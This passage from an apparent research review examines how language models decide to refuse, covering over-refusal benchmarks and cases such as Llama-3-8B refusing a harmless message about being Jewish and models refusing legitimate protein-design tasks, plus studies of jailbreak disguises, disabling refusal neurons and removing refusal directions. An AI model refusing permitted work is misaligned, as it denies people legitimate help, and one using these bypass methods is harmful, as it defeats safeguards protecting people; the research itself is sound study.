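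Plain fine-tuning used the same examples as HARC, so the data do not explain HARC's advantage. But plain fine-tuning lacked the term that protects answers to harmless requests, which may explain some of the difference in over-refusal.

The method is weakest against requests disguised as code. Training lowered their success rate only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. The method's theory predicts this weakness, since coupling can amplify a harmfulness signal but helps little when the model barely registers harm. The drop was larger in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, from 69% to 24%. Someone with access to the weights could undo the protection with about 160 harmful training examples, and Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the method works.

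### When concern and refusal appear

The medical study described earlier, *What the model knows but does not say* (November 2026), examined the timing separately. It used Gemma-3-27B and a second model trained to describe activations in plain language. A third model labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal, without seeing the original request.

Gemma refused 14 requests. While it was processing them, concern was common, but refusal language appeared for only 5. Once it began answering, refusal language appeared for all 14, mostly at the very start. The same concern appeared for the six unsafe requests that Gemma complied with, so concern alone did not predict whether it would refuse.

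The researchers conclude that the commitment to refuse seems to form when the model starts writing. Zhao and colleagues' results put it slightly earlier, at the template tokens just before the answer. The medical study may have missed an earlier signal because it read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. A refusal could also have been present in other layers or in a form that the describing model did not put into words.

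The study used one chat model and only 20 unsafe requests, all of them openly unsafe, so it cannot give reliable rates. The descriptions may also reflect the describing model's training on unsafe requests rather than information in Gemma's activations. The finding is more credible because Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation with a different method.

### Fifty neurons and the refusal template

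Knowing a model's refusal direction does not tell us which parts of the network produce it. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) of the security company Palo Alto Networks looked for those parts among the individual neurons in the layers that process each token position separately.

Researchers measured how strongly a model favours refusing by comparing its scores for first words such as "Sorry" with its scores for words such as "Sure". They then ran each harmful request twice, once as written and once with its alarming words altered. A neuron ranked highly if its activity changed between the two runs and its output affected the gap between the scores. Of the 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B, the 50 highest-ranked were all in the last fifth of the network. Some promoted refusal words and others suppressed compliant ones.

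Disabling these neurons narrowed the gap by 57% on 200 new harmful requests, while disabling 50 random ones had almost no effect. On a further 520 harmful requests, disabling the neurons changed the form of 80% of the answers. More than half of all the answers went from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, and another 18% became hedged or unclear. Only three answers complied, and all three still contained disclaimers.

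Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses. If disabling them had removed the model's recognition of harm, the model should have answered the requests without a warning, as it would ordinary ones. But it still warned about the harm, even after the researchers disabled 500 neurons, so that information must have reached the answer by another route.

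One of the researchers' smaller tests conflicts with their finding of "near-zero harmful compliance" on 520 requests. Qwen had refused 14 of the 16 requests that the researchers used to find the neurons. With the 50 neurons disabled, it complied with 12 of those 14, in answers limited to 60 tokens. A short answer that discusses the topic without a stock refusal might count as compliance in one test and as a warning in the other, but the conflict still makes the near-zero finding less certain.

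Arditi and colleagues used steering to remove the refusal direction at every layer and token position, and the models complied. Liu and colleagues disabled a few neurons near the end of the network, which mainly changed how the answer began. These neurons contribute to the final choice of words, but they are probably not the whole source of the refusal direction.

Unit 42's public summary, *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, describes refusal as located in "a thin template layer" that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable. It recommends external filters, which the company sells, and does not mention that only three of the 520 answers complied. The summary also generalizes from Qwen3-4B's 50 neurons to all aligned models, although the paper found large differences between models. Disabling 50 neurons narrowed the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and had no effect in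 Gemma-2-9B.

### How far a single direction goes

Models also refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer, and a true refusal direction should cover those cases too. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 213 sets of four requests. Each set contained one unanswerable request, for instance about something fictional, one request for something unsafe or private, and a harmless, answerable counterpart to each with nearly the same wording. They tested three chat models, both as released and after further training on the two kinds of refusal.

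For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activations of the answerable requests from those of the refused ones. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The two kinds of refusal therefore have much in common, but their directions are not interchangeable.

A probe trained on safety refusals correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases. A probe trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals also depend on signals about whether the model can answer.

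The researchers call the process "commit-then-specify", in which a shared mechanism commits the model to refusing and later layers specify the grounds. The shared direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" in the final layer. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The order is less certain than the name implies, because the probes could already detect the imbalance between the two kinds of refusal in early layers. The researchers also kept only sets of requests that all six models handled as intended, so borderline cases, where the grounds for refusing might compete, are largely missing.

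A single direction therefore works well for changing whether a model refuses, but it poorly describes what the model has recognised or why it refuses. Adding the shared direction's two variants raised refusal rates by very different amounts across models, most in Llama and least in Gemma. In a worked example, adding the part specific to knowledge refusals made the model cite uncertainty, while adding the part specific to safety refusals made it cite safety. Because steering can change the reason a model gives for refusing the same request, that reason is weak evidence of what triggered the refusal. The trigger for Gemma's warning about the dangers of yoga is known because the researchers added it themselves.

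## What rewording a request reveals

Another way to find out what triggers a refusal is to change the request and see whether the answer changes. A model that relied on keyword matching would refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, and would comply with harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. Most tests measure only one of these two errors, and each can also have other causes.

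### Harmless requests that sound alarming

The best-known test of over-refusal, XSTest, contains 250 handwritten harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe lookalikes. Leading models now make few mistakes on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from an October 2025 release, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.97, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.96 and DeepSeek's R1 0.95. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry *XSTest*, which covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from very good ones. Developers have also had years to train models on similar requests, so a model could learn that killing a computer process is harmless without learning to separate wording from meaning in other requests.

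OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 harmless requests that language models wrote to sound unsafe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used it in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* to audit 21 open models, most of them from older generations. Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.3% to 40.7% and had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03), although 21 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

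| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata often refused harmless requests and often complied with harmful ones, which suggests that it was reacting to the wrong features of the requests, not simply being cautious. Al Hasan and Biswas also describe Llama-3-8B refusing to respond to someone who had written that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. The message was not hateful, but it contained a word that often appears in hateful text.

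Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which agreed well with each other about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* counts refusals by searching for set phrases, so its figures are not directly comparable with theirs.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test. The same group of models refused an average of 12.1% of requests on XSTest, 6.2% on OR-Bench and 40.5% on FalseReject. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the FalseReject requests, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. The refusal rates are high partly because the researchers kept a generated request only if at least one model in a pool refused it, so they are a poor guide to how often people meet unnecessary refusals in ordinary use. Human annotators then chose test requests that seemed sensitive but had a safe answer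 given enough context, so for some of them a cautious partial answer would be reasonable.

### Near-identical tasks with different subjects

A saturated general test can hide large problems in a specialist field. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks and gave each one three targets: an ordinary human protein, one from a higher-risk pathogen, and one that was a toxin or came from a tightly regulated pathogen. They tested 19 models in May 2026, running every request five times. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the models.

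| Model | Human protein | Higher-risk pathogen | Regulated pathogen or toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused at most 6% of the human-protein requests, but three refused more than half. Claude Opus 4.7 refused these harmless requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused every request in the highest-risk group. Refusing all of the highest-risk requests is not necessarily a success, because they described legitimate research; a protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be part of a treatment.

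Changing only the target of a request may not distinguish a model that understands the risk from a keyword matcher, because a pathogen's name is also an alarming word and both could refuse more often when it appears. Comparing tasks is more informative. Anthropic's four models refused every protein-design request about the higher-risk pathogens, but only 35% of requests to write data-analysis scripts about pathogens in the same group, so the name alone did not determine whether the models refused.

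Weidener and colleagues caution that they tested companies' services rather than models in isolation. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) cited safety policy, which is consistent with a filter or a small set of templates. On a subset of 36 requests, rewriting only the system prompt changed refusal rates by 27 to 87 percentage points in models from three other companies. Rates for the two Claude models in that test changed by at most 7 points.

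### Separating harm from wording

A test needs all four combinations of harmful or harmless content with alarming or plain words to measure the effects of meaning and wording separately. The refusal rates below are invented to show the calculation.

| | Alarming words | Plain words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98% | 90% | 94% |
| Harmless | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Average | 59% | 45.5% | |

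The effect of harm is the difference between the row averages, 94 − 10.5 = 83.5 percentage points. The effect of wording is the difference between the column averages, 59 − 45.5 = 13.5 points. This imaginary model responds mainly to harm, but wording has some influence. Alarming words add 19 points for harmless requests and 8 for harmful ones.

A pure keyword matcher would refuse alarmingly worded requests at the same rate whether or not they were harmful. If it refused 98% of them and 1% of plainly worded ones, the effect of wording would be 97 percentage points and the effect of harm would be zero. A model that responded only to harm could refuse 98% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, however they were worded. A test that compared only alarmingly worded harmful requests with plainly worded harmless ones would find a 97-point gap for both models, so it could not distinguish them.

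In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) ran this kind of test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with 120 requests in each group. Kwon fixed the list of alarming words before seeing any results. The table also gives the average score from a probe trained to recognise harmful requests, where 1 means harmful.

| Request | Refused | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.98 |
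| Harmful, plain words | 100% | 0.98 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 59% | 0.23 |
| Harmless, plain words | 8% | 0.04 |

By the same calculation, the effect of harm is 66.5 points and the effect of wording is 25.5. The wording effect comes entirely from harmless requests, because Qwen refused every harmful request in the test and alarming words could not raise that rate.

Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily. The model refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and only 12% of harmless requests with them. The last two figures are the hardest to explain by keyword matching, because the model refused harmful requests without the keywords almost five times as often as harmless requests with them.

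The harmful comparison uses two groups of different requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, sorted by whether they contain words on the list. Kwon describes this as "stripping" alarming words, though no one rewrote the requests. The plain group could still contain revealing phrases that the list missed. The harmless groups come from different collections, XSTest and a set of ordinary instructions called Alpaca, so some of the 51-point gap between them may reflect other differences in style. Kwon treats that gap as an upper limit on the effect of alarming words.

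### How far the harm signal extends

The near-identical probe scores for the two harmful groups suggest that the model's internal signal for harm does not depend on a few keywords. However, the signal was weaker for harmful requests that were less like the probe's training data. Kwon trained the probe on AdvBench and Alpaca, and it gave AdvBench-style requests an average score of 0.97. The average was only 0.49 for XSTest's harmful requests, which are worded differently, and 0.21 for its harmless but alarming requests.

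The difference between 0.49 and 0.21 shows that the probe was responding to more than alarming vocabulary, since both sets contain it. The drop from 0.97 to 0.49 shows that it had also learned something about how AdvBench requests are phrased. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless XSTest requests. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, the probe caught more harmful requests, but false alarms rose to 64%, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use such a probe as a monitor. The broader data did not help much, perhaps because examples of more kinds of harm do not show a probe which alarming requests are harmless.

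The model may recognize that a request is harmful even when the probe score is low. The probe is a simple classifier trained on a narrow set of examples, so it may not detect how the model represents unfamiliar harmful requests. Most of Kwon's paper concerns an attack on the start of the model's answer, which removed nearly all refusals without changing the probe's reading of the request.

Kwon also withdrew an earlier conclusion that refusal relies on a separate feature from harm. It was based on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the directions for harm and refusal on XSTest, but the two-by-two test suggested that the model's many refusals of harmless but alarming requests had lowered the similarity. A low similarity on its own is therefore weak evidence that the features are separate. Zhao and colleagues reported a similarly low figure for the harmfulness and refusal directions in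 Llama 2, but their case does not depend on it because they also found that steering the two directions had different effects.

### Grammar as a rival explanation

According to an analysis posted on an online forum, the refusal direction mostly tracks grammatical register, meaning whether a text is an instruction or a statement. Each of the analysis's 20 sets of short texts had an instruction and a statement with harmful content, and an instruction and a statement with harmless content. For example, one harmless instruction asked for a tutorial on making candles, and the matching statement described candles. The analysis covered nine models, from an 82-million-weight version of GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, some of them without safety training.

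The first direction tested came from the difference between typical refusing phrases and typical complying ones. Register accounted for 0.638 of the variance in where the texts fell along this direction, and content for 0.083. A second direction came from pairs of instructions that differed only in whether their subject was harmful, so register should not have affected it. But register still accounted for 0.613 of the variance, and content for only 0.006.

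These figures seem to contradict Kwon's, but Kwon counted refusals, whereas the forum analysis measured where texts fell along a direction. It did not check whether the models refused those texts or whether steering along the direction changed their behaviour. Its first direction also came from phrases that appear in answers, while Arditi and colleagues took theirs from requests and tested it by steering.

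The contrasts were also unequal in size. Changing the register meant rewriting the sentence, while changing the content often meant replacing a word or two. The analysis averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, which dilutes the effect of a single word. A mechanism for refusing requests also ought to respond differently to a request and a statement about explosives, because the statement gives the model nothing to refuse.

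The near-zero figure for content may also have a technical cause. The second direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The standard version first subtracts the average of the points. Here the points were differences between harmful and harmless instructions, so subtracting their average would remove the shift that the pairs had in common. Arditi and colleagues used that average difference as their direction.

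The forum analysis therefore identifies register as a variable that other studies should control, but it does not show that refusals ignore harm. XSTest is mostly questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca are mostly instructions, so register could explain part of the probe's drop from 0.97 to 0.49 and part of the gap between Kwon's two harmless groups. A direct test would phrase the same request as a question and as an instruction, and count how often a model refuses each.

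### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that putting harmful requests into the past tense was often enough to get leading models to comply. The result became a standard example of brittle safety training, but developers have since replaced the tested models.

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026), a newer study, sorts such failures by the kind of safety check that a disguise is meant to get past. It divides checks by stage (request or answer) and by level (literal patterns or intent), which gives four "checkpoints". Starting from 81 harmful requests, the researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 3,312 cases in total.

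Each answer received a score for how much harmful information it gave: 0 for a full refusal, one-third for a partial leak, two-thirds for most of the information, and 1 for full compliance. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Target of the disguise | Full compliance | Severity-weighted success |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 2–11% | 7–21% |
| Literal check on the request | 3–12% | 8–22% |
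| Intent check on the request | 3–33% | 45–72% |
| Literal check on the answer | 24–61% | 51–87% |
| Intent check on the answer | 33–47% | 78–82% |

Disguising the words of a request barely helped. Character-level disguises did slightly worse than asking directly, and in some cases a model pointed out the trick as it refused. Haiku may have been reacting to the trick too when it refused the spaced-letters request. The models were weaker at judging what the information was for, so giving a legitimate-sounding purpose worked much better, even though such requests often still named the harmful subject and a simple keyword matcher would have kept refusing them.

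The severity-weighted figures probably overstate that weakness. When the request's intent was disguised, GPT-5 complied fully only 7% of the time and Claude only 3%, so most of their scores of 62% and 45% came from partial answers. Asking how investigators detect a crime also differs from asking how to commit it, and some of the information in an answer may be appropriate. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested. It received the category of harm but not the original request, and its labels matched human labels on 91 of 100 answers.

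The results also do not show where inside a system a failure occurred, because the researchers could see only requests and answers. They inferred which checkpoint had failed from the disguise they had used. The disguises aimed at the answer stage also included a legitimate-sounding purpose, so their higher success rates combine two effects. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call the four checkpoints a useful abstraction, since safety training affects a model's behaviour at every stage.

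### Why a miss does not prove keyword matching

When a model refuses a harmful request but complies with a reworded version, keyword matching is only one possible explanation. The new wording may have changed the meaning or made a harmless reading more likely. The model may also have recognised the harm without refusing, as Zhao and colleagues found with some jailbreaks.

A model can also detect meaning imperfectly. People recognise a familiar face less reliably in shadow than in good light, but that does not mean they identify faces by the lighting. Similarly, a model that learned about harm from direct instructions may recognise it less reliably in code or in an unusual style. This would be an example of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, and Chua and colleagues' measurements of reworded requests are consistent with it.

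A reworded request can also succeed by chance. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, someone who tries ten rewordings has about a 65% chance of at least one success, even if rewording has no effect, assuming the attempts are independent. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju repeated a sample of their tests ten times and found that the severity level varied by at most one step in 92% of cases. Studies that report only the best of many attempts need to repeat the original request the same number of times for comparison.

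The evidence for keyword matching would be stronger if a model complied with a clearly harmful request once the alarming words were removed, and also refused a clearly harmless request that contained the same words. Kwon's small models showed the second pattern to some extent and the first only slightly.

### Explaining the request before answering

A model may refuse a harmless request even when it can tell that the request is harmless. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked five chat models to explain each request before answering it. Compliance with XSTest's harmless requests rose in all five, from 86% to 94% in Llama-3-8B and from 52% to 68% in the first 7-billion-weight Gemma, while compliance with the harmful requests stayed at or below 2%. The models could evidently interpret many of the requests they had been refusing.

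This prompt may have worked better than Kim and Kim's generic cue because telling a model to explain the request first makes it harder to open with a refusal, although the two studies also tested different models.

They also fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 2,000 examples, 200 of which were harmful requests. In one version, a short explanation of the request came before each refusal. Llama-2-70B complied with 96% of XSTest's harmless requests after training on explanations written by GPT-4, compared with 64% after training on refusals alone. Compliance with harmful requests changed little, although it rose from 4% to 7% on one test and from 7% to 10% on another for Gemma-2-9B when the pretrained model had written the explanations itself.

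Si and colleagues attribute the improvement to less reliance on sensitive words. When they replaced words such as "kill" with neutral ones, refusals changed less in the models trained with explanations, but they tested only five requests. The explanations also moved the stock refusal away from the start of the training answers, and in Kim and Kim's experiments that change alone reduced over-refusal. Some of the benefit may therefore come from delaying the first words of a refusal, regardless of the explanation's content.

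## When a reasoning model decides to refuse

Two studies of open models seem to disagree about when a reasoning model settles on a refusal. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome is usually settled before any visible reasoning, while Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning helps to cause it.

Researchers can use early activations to predict whether a model will refuse, sample again from a fixed part of the trace, or compare answers with reasoning switched on and off. These methods measure different things, so studies can reach different conclusions that are both true of the same model.

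### Predicting the outcome from the first token

In June 2026, Ri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, which have between 7 and 20 billion weights. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them adversarial, and 2,885 harmless ones from tests of over-refusal. Qwen complied with 87% of the harmful requests, compared with 27% for GPT-OSS, and refused 6% of the harmless ones, compared with 45% for GPT-OSS.

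Their first-token probe had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on refusals and on compliant answers. The text-only control was at chance in three of the models and slightly better, at 0.6, in GPT-OSS.

The researchers also trained probes at 20 points in the prompt. The probes predicted the outcome poorly through most of the request and much better near its end. The predictive information therefore forms late in the prompt, which roughly agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal forms at the template tokens.

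Ri and colleagues measured the gap between the average activations of refusals and compliant answers within the trace, relative to the spread within each group. The gap was large at the first token, shrank through the middle and grew again at the end. Five other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Activations in the middle of a trace also reflect whatever the model is writing at that point, which probably increases the spread within each group, so the smaller gap there does not mean that the decision lapsed.

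### What an early probe leaves open

A probe can score well even when many outcomes are still open. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 requests are always refused, 300 are never refused, and the probe classifies all 600 correctly. The other 400 are each refused half the time, and the probe gives them all the same middling score. Its AUROC would be 0.92 and its balanced accuracy 80%, both within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report. They trained their probe on one answer per request, so its score cannot distinguish a fixed outcome from one that might differ on the next run.

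A probe may also detect what the model is about to write rather than what it will finally conclude. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They took activations from Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, and trained two probes on them. One predicted the candidate the model would mention next and was right 97% of the time. The other predicted the final answer and was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 86% one token before.

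This problem does not arise everywhere. When Han and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, exam-style questions and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention, but they could not tell which of these changes reversed the result. Careful design can rule out some versions of the problem in advance. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) probes for yes-or-no answers just before the trace starts and randomly varies which option letter means "yes", so the probe cannot succeed by predicting a letter.

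For refusals, Ri and colleagues' control rules out the possibility that the first word reveals the outcome. But the activations at that word also help determine the sentence that follows. If refusals and compliant answers tend to start with different kinds of sentences, the probe could be predicting the final outcome only because it predicts the opening sentence.

Some decisions can't be read early in the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. A probe for this choice scored between 0.64 and 0.68 over the first three-quarters of the trace, barely above the 0.63 achieved from text alone, and 0.98 at the end. The researchers conclude that the decision forms late, but warn that activations at the end of a trace may only repeat what the model has just written, which makes the final score hard to interpret.

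Steering can show whether the early activations affect the outcome. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether reasoning models would call an external tool, sometimes before the first reasoning token. Steering along the direction for that choice reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the trace often contained a rationalisation of the new choice. These reversals are better evidence of an early commitment than a probe alone, but they concern tool use rather than refusal, and at the low end of the range most choices did not change.

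### Cutting the trace short

Ri and colleagues next tried to find the point at which the outcome settles. For each request they sampled eight traces and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. The model then gave eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the researchers measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

Four refusals in eight give q = 0.5 and the maximum score of 1. Seven refusals give 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.44. Eight refusals, or none, give 0.

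A model that refused on the toss of a fair coin would score 0.875 on average, not 1, because eight tosses split evenly only 27% of the time and every other split scores lower. For N tosses, the average is 1 − 1/N.

All four models averaged below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace, and the scores fell further at later cuts. An average of 0.2 could mean that each cut trace leads to the same outcome about 94% of the time, or that 77% of the cut traces are completely settled and the other 23% are equally likely to end either way.

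Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly continues a course set at its start, but their method does not fully test this. According to the appendix, they cut the reasoning trace short and force the model to give a final answer. They describe no step in which the model continues the trace from the cut, which would be needed to show whether later reasoning revises the decision.

The outcome can change between two cuts even if disagreement is low at both. If all eight answers comply after 20% of the trace and all eight refuse after the whole trace, disagreement is zero both times. The overall rates suggest that some outcomes did change. GPT-OSS refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, when it had more of its trace, while the other three models tended to comply more.

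### Traces that change direction

In a reasoning trace, a model may seem to weigh a request, with one sentence leaning towards helping and a later one towards refusing. Ri and colleagues tested whether such reversals matter. They sampled four traces for each of 500 requests and had three commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. In 15% to 34% of traces, the stance changed at least once.

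For each change, the researchers cut the trace before and after it and generated 100 answers from each cut. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. When a change did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the refusal rate in the direction the text implied.

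Much of the apparent deliberation in these traces therefore had little effect on the outcome. But the test can miss real effects. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would not be statistically significant, and several such shifts could add up. The test also relies on forced answers and omits reasoning that affects the outcome without a reversal, such as a neutral analysis that ends in a refusal.

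The models differed in how often the changes mattered. Qwen averaged 1.20 changes of stance per trace, and about 8% of them (0.10 per trace) had a significant effect. GPT-OSS changed stance less often, 0.32 times per trace, but about 28% of its changes had a significant effect.

### Comparing whole traces

A model's activations at the end of a prompt are the same every time it runs on that prompt. If two reasoning traces for the same request lead to different outcomes, the difference must come from text the model wrote after the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues used this fact to test whether the trace affects refusal.

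The study used 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five public test sets. The comparison of traces included 500 more borderline requests, because some models refused nearly everything in the original set. Each model generated five traces per request and five answers from each trace. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B acted as the judge and scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for detailed, convincing compliance.

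The researchers then compared two standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread. One covers all 25 answers to a request, and the other covers only the answers that follow a single trace. If the decision depended entirely on the trace, the scores would vary widely overall but not at all within each trace.

| Model | Average score | Spread across all traces | Spread within a trace |
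|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the spread in every model. Some of this reduction would appear even if the trace had no influence, because the spread tends to be smaller across five answers than across 25. If a model complied with a request 10% of the time regardless of its trace, the expected spread would be about 0.28 across 25 answers but under 0.20 across five. Sample size could therefore explain much of the drop in the first three models, but not the drop of more than 90% in GPT-OSS, where the trace almost completely determined the answer.

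Individual requests are stronger evidence. For some requests in each model, the refusal rate varied widely between traces, but answers that followed the same trace almost always agreed. GPT-OSS, for example, wrote five traces for a request to argue on social media that surrogacy should be banned. Two of the traces led to compliance almost every time, and three led to refusal every time. If the trace made no difference and each answer were a coin toss, the chance that all five groups of five answers would be unanimous would be about one in a million. The researchers found at least 32 such requests in each model they studied further, so the outcomes of these requests were not fixed before the model started writing.

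### Writing the rest of the trace again

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for where in the trace such outcomes settle. For each of two models, they took 32 of these requests and cut the traces after each sentence. The model then wrote the rest of the trace and a new answer ten times from each cut. Later reasoning could therefore still change the outcome, which it can't when the model is forced to answer at the cut.

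In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread fell sharply near the start of the trace and stayed low. For many requests, the first sentence was enough to determine whether the model refused. In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread shrank more gradually, so sentences throughout the trace could still affect the decision.

The contrast may come from training. DeepSeek made the first model by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the traces of a larger one. The researchers suggest that this can teach a model to imitate deliberation without gaining its full function. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning, including training to reason about safety rules. But GPT-OSS also has more than twice as many weights, and the study compared only one model of each type in this way.

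### The opening sentence

To test the effect of the first sentence directly, the researchers took several openings that the distilled Llama model had written for the same request and had the model continue each one 15 times. Two of the openings for a request about identity theft described nearly the same task. The model refused all 15 times after the one that presented the question as another person's, but its average compliance score was 0.98 after the one that took up the problem as its own.

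The framing did not fully predict an opening's effect, since some openings of the second kind gave mixed results. But the same sentences had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on outputs from the same larger model. Both models may have inherited an association between certain openings and refusal. The researchers did not test the larger model itself or try openings from Qwen on Llama.

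Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found independent support in the same two distilled models. Changing only the first token of the trace to a safety-related word reduced harmful compliance from 49% to 20% in the Qwen model and from 37% to 4% in the Llama model. The models normally opened with words such as "Okay", even when they went on to refuse. A signal associated with refusal also dropped sharply when the distilled models began to write, compared with ordinary chat models from the same families.

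The first words of the trace strongly affect these models, but a different opening can make a model more cautious without helping it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In the same study, starting the trace with a reminder about safety raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5% to 22% in the Llama model and from 13% to 38% in the Qwen model.

Qi and colleagues found that the first few words of an answer largely determine whether a chat model refuses. In distilled reasoning models, the opening of the reasoning trace seems to play a similar role. The model may write hundreds of words before answering, but nothing requires it to reconsider its initial decision about whether to refuse.

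### Refusal directions in the prompt and the trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal directions from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and, separately, from the tokens of the trace. The directions from the two sources were generally not very similar. This is consistent with the decision to refuse depending on both the prompt and the trace, although the directions could also differ because the text does.

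Removing either direction made all four models comply more often with harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than in chat models. It also usually reduced scores on unrelated reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, the distilled Llama model had an average compliance score of 0.89 after the trace direction was removed and 0.29 after the prompt direction was removed. In the other three models, removing the prompt direction had the larger effect.

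These experiments do not show when the model decides whether to refuse, because the researchers removed the direction at every token in both the prompt and the trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the trace itself can carry and reinforce the signal to refuse or comply in the distilled Llama model.

### How both studies can be right

A reasoning trace can determine whether a model refuses even if the decision is fixed in the trace's opening. Suppose the first sentence determines whether the model refuses, and that sentence varies between runs. Different traces will then lead to different outcomes, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found, and the outcome will be settled well before the first cut at 20% of the trace, as Ri and colleagues found.

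The choice of requests also matters. Ri and colleagues average over all their requests, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence test uses only requests whose outcome varied between traces. In the second study, GPT-OSS gave nearly the same result every time for most requests. Such clear cases can give a probe a high average score even if a minority of borderline requests remain undecided until late in the trace. Ri and colleagues cite similar findings from ordinary reasoning problems, where researchers could often read the final answer early for easy questions but much less reliably for hard ones.

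An accurate early probe could also reflect a strong tendency that later text sometimes overrides. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that signs of refusal can disappear in the last few tokens of a trace. The requests whose outcome varied between traces did not follow a fast path, even if the first sentence settled the outcome, because it was still open when the model started writing. Requests that always end in refusal may follow a fast path, but neither study shows how many do.

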